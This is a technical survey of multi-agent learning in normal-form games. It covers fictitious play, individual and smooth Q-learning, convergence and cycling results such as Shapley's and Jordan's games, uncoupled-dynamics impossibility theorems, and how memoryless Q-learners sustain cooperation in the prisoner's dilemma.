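Each run of identical rounds is one round longer than the run before it. After 100 runs, or 5,050 rounds, the matcher believes that the mismatcher plays heads 51% of the time, and the mismatcher's belief about the matcher is even closer to 50%. The matcher's average payoff is about 0.01, compared with 0 in equilibrium. The beliefs converge to the equilibrium, but the players never play it, because each repeats one action for longer and longer stretches.

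Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that beliefs converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. A later proof by Harris, which Ozdaglar and colleagues describe, treats time as continuous. Let x and y be the average past play of players 1 and 2, and a* and b* their current best responses to those averages. Each average moves towards the current best response, so x changes at the rate a* − x and y at the rate b* − y. Define

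$$V=\max_a u_1(a,y)+\max_b u_2(x,b).$$

In a zero-sum game V is the total that the two players could gain by abandoning x and y for best responses. It is never negative, and it is zero only in equilibrium. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=u_1(a^*,b^*)+u_2(a^*,b^*)-V=-V,$$

because the payoffs of any pair of actions cancel. V therefore shrinks exponentially. One unit of this time corresponds to multiplying the number of rounds by about 2.7, which makes V fall in proportion to 1/T after T rounds.

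Convergence can be much slower when play happens in separate rounds. In the matching pennies example, the error in beliefs falls as 1/√k after k rounds, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate in all zero-sum games. Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproves the conjecture with a game of ten actions per player in which the rate is k^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first step. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many rounds instead of a hundred. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) proves that the exponent can be as close to zero as one likes.

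Average play can also approach the set of equilibria without settling on one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies zero-sum games in which one player has a range of equilibrium policies, each of which plays every action with positive probability. In one example, player 1 may choose its first action with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Moon proves that if player 1 starts without prior beliefs, its average play approaches this range but never converges to a single point in it, however the players break ties.

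### Common interests and potential games

Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges in common-interest games, and extended the result to potential games. A potential game has a single function of everyone's actions, the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Its potential is 0 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one defects and 1.5 if both defect, so players who switch actions to raise their own payoffs end at mutual defection.

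The equilibrium the players reach may not be a good one. Suppose each player earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. A is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other will choose A with a probability above 1/3. If both players start with a probability below 1/3, they choose B forever.

Beliefs can converge to an equilibrium even while the players earn nothing. Suppose both players earn 1 if their choices agree and 0 otherwise, and player 1 slightly expects A while player 2 slightly expects B. Player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. Each sees that it guessed wrong, and if the initial leanings were slight enough, both switch. Their choices differ in every later round too. Each player's belief that the other will choose A converges to one half, which matches the equilibrium in which both randomise independently and earn 0.5 a round on average.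 These two players earn 0 because they always switch at the same time.

Moon also lists as convergent the games in which one player has two actions and the other has any number, provided the payoffs avoid certain coincidences. Without that condition, even games with two actions each can fail to converge under some ways of breaking ties. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that convergence in potential games can take exponentially long in the worst case. Lloyd Shapley found a variant of rock-paper-scissors, with three actions per player, in which fictitious play never converges.

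### Individual Q-learning

An independent learner cannot form beliefs of this kind because it does not see what the opponent does. Leslie and Collins (2005) showed in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* that it can still learn what it needs from its payoffs.

They had to change two parts of ordinary Q-learning. The first was the choice of action. A learner that relies only on values generally cannot play a Nash equilibrium that requires mixing. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, heads and tails earn the same, so the values give the learner no reason to play them equally often. Leslie and Collins therefore use a smoothed best response, which in its most common form chooses action a with probability

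$$\beta(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}.$$

If two actions have equal values, the learner plays them equally often. A high temperature τ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a low one makes the learner almost always choose the action with the highest value.

The second change concerns the update. After playing a and receiving the payoff r, the learner sets

$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\frac{\alpha_k}{\beta(a)}\,[\,r-Q(a)\,]$$

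and leaves its other values alone. Dividing by the probability of the chosen action compensates for how rarely the learner updates some of its values. Suppose α is 0.01 and the learner plays heads 80% of the time. When it plays heads it corrects 1.25% of the error, and when it plays tails it corrects 5%. On average, each value is corrected by 1% of its error per round.

In general, if the opponent's policy in round k is σ_k, the expected change in Q(a) is

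$$\beta(a)\cdot\frac{\alpha_k}{\beta(a)}\,[\,u(a,\sigma_k)-Q(a)\,]=\alpha_k\,[\,u(a,\sigma_k)-Q(a)\,].$$

The probability β(a) has cancelled, so every action's value moves at the same expected rate. Applying this update again and again turns each Q-value into a weighted average of past expected payoffs, plus noise and a remnant of the starting value, which both fade. After K rounds, numbered from 1,

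$$Q(a)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,u(a,\sigma_k)=u\Big(a,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\sigma_k\Big),\qquad w_k=\alpha_k\prod_{l=k+1}^{K}(1-\alpha_l).$$

Expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the average can move inside the payoff function. Because the weights w_k do not depend on a, all the Q-values are then payoffs against the same policy, the weighted average of what the opponent has played. This average is the learner's fictitious opponent. With α_k = 1/k the weights are equal, as in fictitious play.

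Ordinary Q-learning can leave a learner with estimates that don't match the payoffs against any single opponent strategy, such as 2.4 for cooperation and 1.5 for defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Donmez and Sayin (2024), in *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations*, prove that under individual Q-learning in zero-sum and potential games, the distance between the Q-values and the payoffs against the opponent's average play goes to zero with probability 1. In the continuous-time equations behind the theorem, this distance shrinks exponentially in any game, because both quantities move towards the same target at the same rate.

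### Why the learners converge

The learner now gives a smoothed best response to the opponent's average play, and the opponent does the same. With x and y again standing for average play, the expected motion follows the smooth best-response equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\beta_1(y)-x,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\beta_2(x)-y.$$

Real updates are noisy, because both the learner's choice and the opponent's are random. The noise has mean zero given the past and bounded variance. If the learning rates meet the two conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem, the noise accumulated over any fixed stretch of this time becomes negligible, and the learners follow the equation ever more closely. It remains to show that the solutions of the equation converge.

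In zero-sum games the argument resembles Harris's. Let H be the entropy of a policy, which is largest when the policy is uniform. The smoothed best response above is the policy that maximises the expected payoff plus τH. Let V now be the total amount the two players could add to this sum by switching to their smoothed best responses. The payoffs cancel as before, and because entropy is concave, its contribution can only make V fall faster, so dV/dt ≤ −V.

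In partnership games, each player's movement towards its smoothed best response raises the sum of the common payoff at (x, y) and τ times the players' entropies. This sum is bounded, and it rises until play reaches a point where neither average moves. There may be several such points. According to *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017), the convergence result for two-player partnership games holds when there are countably many equilibria. If the equilibria form a continuum, learners might approach the set without settling at one point in it.

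In *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, Leslie and Collins (2002) had reached the same equation without dividing by probabilities. In their algorithm, each player stores a policy separately from its Q-values and changes it much more slowly, so the values have time to become accurate for the opponent's current policy. The players don't have to know that they are playing a game. They also show that, in any game, if the algorithm converges, it converges to a Nash distribution.

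Unlike in fictitious play, the players' actual policies converge here, not only their averages. Near the limit, each player independently draws its action at random from nearly the right distribution, so two partners cannot keep miscoordinating by switching actions at the same time.

### What the temperature costs

At a resting point of the equation, x = β₁(y) and y = β₂(x), so each player's policy is a smoothed best response to the other's. Such a pair of policies is called a Nash distribution. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) notes that it is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game that also rewards players for randomising. In the original game, a player can usually still gain by switching to an exact best response, but by at most τ log|A|, because the smoothed best response maximises the sum of payoff and τH, and the entropy H is at most log|A| for |A| actions. *Beyond Strict Competition*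 (2023) likewise treats these points as approximate Nash equilibria whose error depends on the players' temperatures.

If the matcher in matching pennies wins 3 when both players choose heads, and all other payoffs stay the same, both players choose heads a third of the time in the Nash equilibrium.

| Temperature | Matcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays heads | Matcher's gain from best response | Mismatcher's gain from best response | Upper bound |
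|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.53 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 47% | 31% | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 32% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Nash equilibrium | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Designers who want a result close to Nash equilibrium might therefore choose a very low temperature, but this makes learning harder because small errors in the estimates then change behaviour greatly. If a learner overrates heads by 0.05 relative to tails, it plays heads 51% of the time at τ = 1 and 99% of the time at τ = 0.01.

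Low temperatures also require smaller learning rates. In ordinary matching pennies the learners circle the equilibrium as they approach it, and they circle faster when τ is low. Close to the equilibrium, an average update brings them nearer only if α is below 2τ²/(1 + τ²). This bound is about 0.02 at τ = 0.1 and 0.0002 at τ = 0.01. A learner with α_k = 1/k takes 5,000 rounds to reach the smaller value.

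Finally, the division becomes a problem when the learner almost never plays an action. If α is 0.01 and the probability is 0.001, the step would be 10 times the error. Donmez and Sayin cap the multiplier at 1, which keeps the estimates bounded, but the equal-rate property fails while the cap applies. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the probability of an action can be as low as two in a billion. With α_k = 1/k, the cap could therefore still apply almost 500 million rounds into the game. The convergence theorem still holds, since it concerns the limit, but it is of little use for predicting the result of a run of a million rounds.

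### More players and partial observation

In a polymatrix game, every player plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours in a network and must use the same policy in all of them. The game is weighted zero-sum if the players' payoffs, each multiplied by some fixed positive weight, always add to zero. Such a game can have many Nash equilibria that give the same player different payoffs, which cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game.

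Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, proved that smooth Q-learning converges in all of these games to a unique Nash distribution, which they call a quantal response equilibrium. Convergence is exponentially fast from any starting point that gives every action some probability. Their result is for a continuous-time equation in which all of a player's Q-values move at the same rate, as they do on average in individual Q-learning. It does not directly cover learners that take noisy steps.

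Convergence is guaranteed only if every player's temperature is positive. The proof tracks a weighted distance between the current policies and the Nash distribution, and each player's contribution to shrinking that distance is multiplied by its temperature. Leonardos and colleagues found networks in which play cycles if some players do not explore. When all temperatures are positive but close to zero, the unique limit is close to one of the game's Nash equilibria, so exploration also selects among the equilibria.

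Donmez and Sayin let each player see the actions of some opponents but not others. The player keeps a belief about each opponent it sees, as in fictitious play. It subtracts the payoff it earned against those opponents from its total payoff and applies individual Q-learning to the remainder, so it must know its payoffs against them. If all players follow this rule, their average play approaches the set of quantal response equilibria with probability 1 in zero-sum and potential polymatrix games, regardless of who can see whom. The case in which no player sees any other extends Leslie and Collins's result to more than two players.

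Observation still affects how fast players learn. Donmez and Sayin simulated random games with four players, three actions each and τ = 0.25 for a million rounds, with 50 trials for each level of visibility. Learning was fastest when all players could observe each other and slowest when none could. With limited or no observation, learning took longer in potential games than in zero-sum games because the equilibria of the potential games were less mixed, so players tried some actions less often and their Q-values adjusted more slowly.

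*The Harder Path* (2026) proves that when players learn an exact zero-sum equilibrium from their payoffs alone, the error of their current policies after T rounds cannot in general shrink faster than T^(−1/4), while the error of their average policies can shrink as T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 100 million rounds for current policies and 10,000 for average policies. The closer one player comes to its equilibrium policy, the less the payoffs of the other player's actions differ, and the less the other player can learn from them. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) lists algorithms for players who do not see each other's actions, and the best guarantee among them matches the T^(−1/4) limit up to logarithmic factors and the size of the game. The limit does not apply to a Q-learner with a fixed temperature, because its target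 is a Nash distribution instead of an exact equilibrium.

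## Games in which learners cycle instead of settling

Fictitious play and individual Q-learning converge in zero-sum games and in common-interest games. In some games that mix conflict with common interest, the same learners circle the equilibrium forever. The learners in this section still have no memory of the previous round, and the equilibria are those of the stage game.

### Shapley's game

Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) disproved a conjecture that fictitious play converges in every game, using the variant of rock-paper-scissors mentioned above. Player 1 earns 1 if the two choices match, and player 2 earns 1 if its choice beats player 1's. All other payoffs are 0. In the table, player 1 chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

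| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Paper** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Scissors** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium both players choose each action a third of the time, and each earns 1/3 a round on average.

Under fictitious play, player 1 copies the action that player 2 has chosen most often so far, and player 2 plays whatever beats player 1's most frequent action. Suppose player 1 starts with counts of 0.6 for player 2 playing rock and 0.3 for paper, and player 2 starts with counts of 0.3 for player 1 playing paper and 0.6 for scissors. The counts are fractions to avoid ties.

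| Rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Who earns 1 | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | player 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | rock | paper | player 2 | 2 |
| 4–6 | paper | paper | player 1 | 3 |
| 7–12 | paper | scissors | player 2 | 6 |
| 13–21 | scissors | scissors | player 1 | 9 |
| 22–35 | scissors | rock | player 2 | 14 |
| 36–56 | rock | rock | player 1 | 21 |

In round 7 player 2 switches to scissors, but player 1 keeps playing paper until player 2 has played scissors more often than paper. This takes as many rounds as paper's lead over scissors, which grows with the length of past runs. Apart from rounding, each run is as long as the runs one and three places before it combined. The ratio of successive runs therefore approaches the solution of θ³ = θ² + 1, about 1.466, which is the constant Shapley found. When the same pair of actions recurs six runs later, it lasts about 9.9 times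 as long.

Each late run makes up about 32% of all rounds played by the time it ends, so the averages cannot settle. The share of rounds in which player 1 has chosen paper keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%. In matching pennies, by contrast, each run is only one round longer than the last, so a single run affects the average less and less.

Each player keeps an accurate record of past play and best responds to it, but the record is a poor prediction of the next round. Shapley proved that this cycling occurs in a class of games with similarly ordered payoffs, regardless of how players break ties or whether they move at the same time. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), his result overturned a widespread belief that learning was the natural justification for assuming equilibrium play.

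Both players do better on average in the cycle than in equilibrium. They never play a pair of actions that gives both of them 0, so their payoffs add up to 1 in every round, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium. In the long run, each player's average payoff stays between about 0.41 and 0.59, above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3.

Wu, Mu and Yang (2024), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games*, plot a path of play that looks far more irregular than Shapley's cycle, in a game with three actions per player. They also prove that continuous-time fictitious play converges in games of this size if neither player has a mixed policy that would make the other indifferent among all three actions.

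### Three-player matching pennies

James Jordan published another difficult example in 1993. Three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 by matching player 2, player 2 earns 1 by matching player 3, and player 3 earns 1 by differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads half of the time. If all three choose heads, player 3 wants to switch to tails. Player 2 then wants to switch too, followed by player 1, after which player 3 wants to return to heads.

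Leslie and Collins proved that their learners, which store a policy separately from their Q-values, may fail to converge in both Shapley's game and Jordan's. The learners follow the smooth best-response equation, which at low temperatures has an unstable resting point and a cycle that attracts nearby paths. Near the resting point, a small change in one player's policy changes another's smoothed best response by a factor of 1/(3τ) in Shapley's game and 1/(2τ) in Jordan's, where τ is the temperature. Deviations grow if this factor exceeds 2, so the resting point is unstable for τ below 1/6 in Shapley's game and below 1/4 in Jordan's. Individual Q-learning follows the same equation, so the same limits apply.

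### Learning at different speeds

Leslie and Collins address the cycling by having each player adapt at a different rate. If λₙ¹ and λₙ² are the rates at which players 1 and 2 change their policies in round n, the ratio λₙ¹/λₙ² must go to zero as n grows. Both players still update their Q-values faster than their policies.

From player 2's point of view, player 1 then hardly moves. The fictitious opponent is almost the real one, and player 2 settles on its smoothed best response β₂(π₁) to player 1's policy π₁. Player 1 in effect always faces an opponent that has finished adapting, so only player 1's policy needs an equation:

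$$\frac{d\pi_1}{dt}=\beta_1(\beta_2(\pi_1))-\pi_1$$

In Jordan's game, suppose player 1 is the slowest learner and plays heads more than half of the time. Player 3 then plays heads less than half of the time, and so does player 2, who wants to match player 3. Player 1's smoothed best response is then also to play heads less than half of the time, so its policy moves back towards the equilibrium. If player 1 starts below one half, its probability of heads moves up for the same reason.

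In Shapley's game, player 1's policy has two free probabilities, so it moves in a plane. Leslie and Collins show that the equation shrinks every small area in that plane. The area inside a closed cycle would stay the same size, so no cycle can exist and player 1 converges to the unique resting point.

The players do not need to agree on their speeds in advance. Each can draw an exponent ρ at random between 0.5 and 1 and use the learning rate n^(−ρ). But the speeds may take very long to separate. At τ = 0.1 in Shapley's game, one player has to adapt about 12 times as fast as the other before the equilibrium becomes stable. Reaching that ratio takes about 4,000 rounds with exponents of 0.6 and 0.9, and more than 60 billion with 0.6 and 0.7.

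The remedy also has theoretical limits. With three or more players, the players who adapt at intermediate speeds must have a single point to settle on for each policy of the slower players. This condition can fail in common-interest games, where the faster players may have several equilibria to choose from. Leslie and Collins did not find a proof that covers all two-player games.

### What players cannot learn without knowing each other's payoffs

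Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that such failures do not depend on players using best responses. They call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment ignores the other players' payoff functions:

$$\frac{dx^i}{dt}=F^i(x;\,u^i)$$

Here x contains all players' current policies and uⁱ is player i's own payoff function. The rule may use everyone's policies and need not improve the player's payoff. Hart and Mas-Colell assume that it is deterministic and continuously differentiable, and that it depends on the past only through x. They consider families in which every game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and require that play converge to it from every starting point and that small deviations from it die out exponentially. They prove that for some games, including Jordan's, no uncoupled rule can meet these requirements in every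 game of a family that includes all sufficiently similar games.

The proof for Jordan's game uses a version in which each player wants to differ from the next, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Player 3 gets a payoff of *a* for playing heads against player 1's tails, and 1 for playing tails against player 1's heads. In equilibrium, player 1 must make player 3 indifferent between heads and tails, so player 1 plays heads with probability *a*/(1 + *a*).

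Suppose player 1 plays heads 51% of the time and the other two players 50%. If a is about 1.04, this is the equilibrium, so player 1 must stay at 51%. Player 1's rule does not depend on a, so player 1 must also stay at 51% when a = 1, even though its equilibrium probability is then 50%. The same argument applies to the other two players, so none of them corrects a small deviation of its own while the others are at 50%.

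In the matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium, each diagonal entry measures how a player reacts to its own deviation. These entries are all zero, and the matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues also sum to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts, which they would need for deviations to die out exponentially.

The theorem also helps explain why learners do better in the games of the previous section. In a zero-sum game, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell make the same point about potential games, where a player can infer what matters about the other's payoffs from its own.

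An independent learner is uncoupled because it sees only its own rewards. Leslie and Collins's result with different learning rates does not contradict the theorem, because their learners are designed to reach a Nash distribution rather than a Nash equilibrium. The two coincide in Jordan's game but differ in most of the similar games used in the proof.

### A game whose equilibria form a loop

If players could use each other's payoffs, they could compute an equilibrium and move straight to it. But in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved that even these coupled rules face a limit, although under a stricter definition of convergence. The result covers continuous, deterministic rules that use only the current policies. Under the stricter definition, a rule converges only if its chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria, which excludes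 cycles elsewhere. A point is chain recurrent if play starting there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way.

In one two-player game with three actions per player, no such rule reaches equilibrium from every starting point. The game's equilibria form a closed six-sided loop inside the four-dimensional space of policies. The loop has a hole, so if every path ended there, the space of policies would need to have a hole too, and it has none. Similarly, water on a disc can flow out to the rim from almost everywhere, but it must flow from a source somewhere inside.

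These games are degenerate, meaning that the loop exists only because certain payoffs are exactly equal. In a nondegenerate game, a rule that picks one equilibrium and heads towards it, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium on the way, can satisfy the definition used by Milionis and colleagues. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a rule that heads for a chosen equilibrium converges from every starting point even in the degenerate game, if the whole loop need not attract play uniformly.

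Such a rule isn't a plausible model of learning, because a player must find the equilibrium before taking the first step. Biggar and colleagues prove that computing a single step of the rule for every game is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. They conjecture that if any rule converges to equilibrium in all games and each of its steps is quick to compute, then there is a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria. The conjecture is hard to prove because a rule with easy steps might need exponentially many of them.

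### Approximate equilibria, random search and correlated play

Accepting approximate equilibria does not fully remove the obstacle. For games with payoffs between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues extend their impossibility result to policies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, for ε up to about 0.09. The extended result holds for a set of games with positive measure, so it no longer depends on exact coincidences in the payoffs. But it applies only to learning rules that make every approximate equilibrium chain recurrent, so it does not rule out a rule that converges to just one of them.

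Randomness can get around both theorems. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1, if the game has one. For example, each player can repeat their action if nobody changed actions between the last two rounds and their own action was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Once they have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes actions again. This trial-and-error search can be slow. If two players have ten actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium, the probability that they play it in two given rounds of random choices is 1 in 10,000. Players also need to see each other's actions, which independent learners cannot do. Shapley's game has no pure equilibrium, so the search would never end.

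Uncoupled rules can also converge to the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a common signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by departing from the recommendation. Suppose the signal in Shapley's game picks one of the six pairs of actions in the cycle with equal probability. If it recommends rock to player 1, player 2 is equally likely to play rock or paper. Rock and paper each earn player 1 an average of 1/2, and scissors earns 0, so player 1 has no reason to depart. Player 2 has no reason to depart either, and both earn 1/2 a round instead of the 1/3 they earn at the Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that some coordination must come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

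### Chaotic learning

Cycles also appear in the standard continuous-time equation for smooth Q-learning. If x_a is the probability of action a and r_a its current expected payoff, then

$$\frac{1}{x_a}\frac{dx_a}{dt}=r_a-\sum_b x_b r_b-\tau\Big(\ln x_a-\sum_b x_b\ln x_b\Big)$$

Actions with above-average payoffs become more likely, and the term with τ pulls the policy back towards uniform play. When τ = 0, there is no exploration and the equation is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) found that the time averages of its solutions have the same long-run behaviour as continuous-time fictitious play in several examples, including Jordan's game.

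Play can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting policies grow until the resulting paths no longer resemble each other. Milionis and colleagues cite numerical studies in which chaos appears even in small games and seems typical of larger ones. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) reports that when players explore little, chaos becomes more likely as their number grows.

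Learning in discrete steps is another source of instability. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three learning rules that all approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink. With larger steps, the rules can behave very differently, with outcomes ranging from convergence to chaos, even in symmetric games with two actions per player.

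### How much exploration forces convergence

*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) proves that continuous-time Q-learning converges to a unique Nash distribution in any game if the temperature, which controls how much learners explore, is high enough. The sufficient temperature rises with the number of players, which *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* describes as a strong barrier to guaranteeing convergence in large groups. That paper derives a separate condition for network games, in which players interact only with their neighbours.

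Jordan's game shows how a network can limit the exploration needed for learners to settle. N players stand in a ring, and each wants to match the next, except the last, who wants to differ from the first. The equilibrium becomes stable once the exploration rate τ exceeds cos(π/N)/2, which is 0 for two players, 0.25 for three, about 0.48 for ten, and always below 0.5. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports a similar threshold in simulations of large coordination games. Below it, learners converge to one of several resting points, and above it only one resting point remains.

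How much this exploration reduces payoffs depends on the game. In Shapley's game, any temperature above 1/6 makes the equilibrium stable, and each player then earns 1/3 a round. Players who keep cycling under fictitious play earn a combined 1 a round, so convergence reduces their joint payoff by a third. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* gives a general condition under which learners that do not converge earn more in total than they would at the equilibrium.

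In other games exploration barely lowers payoffs and can even raise them. In the earlier common-interest game, where choosing A together pays each player 2 and choosing B together pays 1, the resting point near B disappears above a temperature of about 0.32. At the only one left, both players choose A more than 99% of the time and each earns almost 2. Players stuck on B could therefore move to A by raising their temperature for a while and then lowering it. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) analyses such temporary increases in games with two actions per player. In some of these games, players end at the same equilibrium wherever they start. In others the result depends on how much each player explores and whether they explore at the same time, so a player cannot tell in advance which equilibrium it will reach.

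## The prisoner's dilemma between learners without memory

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner without memory can find its best response without knowing the opponent's policy. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q a round on average and defecting earns 3.5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2.5q. Defecting is better by 1 − 0.5q, which is at least 0.5 for every q. The learner would therefore defect if the real opponent were equivalent to a fixed one. A positive discount factor doesn't change this, because without memory the current action doesn't affect future play.

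The game is also a potential game, so fictitious play leads to mutual defection, and individual Q-learning ends up close to it if the temperature is low. Ordinary epsilon-greedy Q-learners still cooperate most of the time under some settings. The examples below use γ = 0 unless stated otherwise.

### A different opponent for each action

An ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it takes, so its two estimates come from different rounds. If two learners tend to switch between cooperating and defecting at about the same time, their actions mostly match, and each learner's estimates can approach 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

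Like the earlier estimates of 2.4 and 1.5, these two numbers fit no single opponent, since 3 implies one that always cooperates and 1 implies one that always defects. The learner has a separate fictitious opponent for each action. If its value of cooperating implies an opponent that cooperates with probability q_C, and its value of defecting implies one that cooperates with probability q_D, the learner prefers cooperating when

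$$3q_C > 1+2.5\,q_D.$$

This can't happen if the two probabilities are equal. If q_D is 0, however, any q_C above 1/3 is enough.

Two learners that never explore can cooperate forever. If both value defecting at 1 and cooperating at 1.1, they cooperate, each earn 3, and raise the value of cooperating towards 3. Neither tries defecting again, so the value of defecting stays at 1.

### One cycle of defection and return

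Exploration should correct the mistake, because a learner that defects on a cooperator earns 3.5. Suppose two learners with α = 0.1 start with values of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Each exploratory defection against a cooperator closes a tenth of the gap between the value of defecting and 3.5. That value is 2.63 after 10 such defections and 2.72 after 11.

Suppose learner 1 has explored 10 times and learner 2 has explored 11 times, with enough rounds between explorations for the value of cooperating to return to 3 each time. Learner 1 now explores once more. The table shows the Q-values after each round.

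| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 1's values: cooperate / defect | Learner 2's values: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | | | 3.00 / 2.63 | 3.00 / 2.72 |
| 1 | defects (exploring) | cooperates | 3.00 / 2.72 | 2.70 / 2.72 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | 2.70 / 2.72 | 2.70 / 2.79 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 2.70 / 2.54 | 2.70 / 2.61 |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 2.73 / 2.54 | 2.73 / 2.61 |

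The exploratory defection makes learner 2 lose its payoff for one round, which is enough to make it prefer defecting. Learner 2 then defects, which has the same effect on learner 1. In round 3 both defect, and the value of defecting falls for both. Because neither cooperates in that round, the value of cooperating stays at 2.70, and both return to cooperating. After round 3, learner 1's value of cooperating corresponds to an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, and its value of defecting to one that cooperates 62% of the time.

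### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this mechanism spontaneous coupling. The learners explore independently, but their estimates move together because each learner's payoff depends on both actions.

They study a family of prisoner's dilemmas in which two players each have $2 and can put it into a shared pool. The pool multiplies the money by a factor g between 1 and 2 and splits it equally. Investing counts as cooperating, so R = 2g, T = 2 + g, P = 2 and S = g. Defecting earns 2 − g more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

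Banchio and Mantegazza prove their theorem by making the learning steps smaller and more frequent until the randomness averages out and the Q-values follow their expected changes. They also assume that both learners start with the same Q-values, so the two learners' values stay equal to each other. When both learners prefer cooperating, exploration can raise the value of defecting above the value of cooperating. When both prefer defecting, the value of defecting can fall quickly. If both movements push the learners back to the point where the two values are equal, the learners stay there and divide their time between the actions. The cycle in the table shrinks to this point as the steps become smaller.

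Whether such a point exists depends on the threshold

$$\underline\varepsilon(g)=1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

If the exploration rate is at or above the threshold, learners end up preferring defection from every symmetric starting point. If it is below, some starting points still lead to defection, and others lead to the point of equal values, where the learners prefer cooperating at least half of the time. Their formulas give these results:

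| g | Gain from defecting | Exploration rate that ends cooperation | Share of time preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 99% |

The discount factor does not affect the last two columns. For T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.48. At ε = 0.1, both Q-values settle near 2.85 and the learners prefer cooperating 98% of the time.

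If the learners start with different Q-values, the averaged equations can be chaotic. In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations (α = 0.05, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9), the share of time spent cooperating still fitted the formula reasonably well.

Banchio and Mantegazza's formula fits worse at other settings. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated the same games and measured how often learners preferred cooperating in the last fifth of each run. When they reduced ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, cooperation became less common for g up to 1.6, whereas the formula predicts more cooperation with less exploration. Reducing the discount factor, which does not appear in the formula, from 0.99 to 0.01 also made cooperation much less common in these games. At ε = 0.00001, reducing α from 0.05 to 0.005 raised the g at which cooperation appeared from about 1.6 to about 1.8, although smaller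 learning steps should have improved the approximation.

Xu and Zhao attribute the differences to the assumption that both learners stay identical. Real learners update on individual random payoffs, so their Q-values drift apart. If they drift far enough, the learners fall into mutual defection and rarely get out.

### When exploration becomes rare

Two learners that start by valuing cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1 can reach mutual defection when only one of them explores. After 16 exploratory defections, learner 1 values defecting at 3.04 and keeps defecting. Learner 2 still values defecting at 1, so it keeps cooperating and earns 0 in every round. After 11 such rounds in total, it values cooperating at 0.94 and starts to defect. Learner 1 then earns less from defecting and sometimes returns to cooperating, but learner 2 no longer cooperates. Within a hundred rounds, both value cooperating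 at less than 1 and defect.

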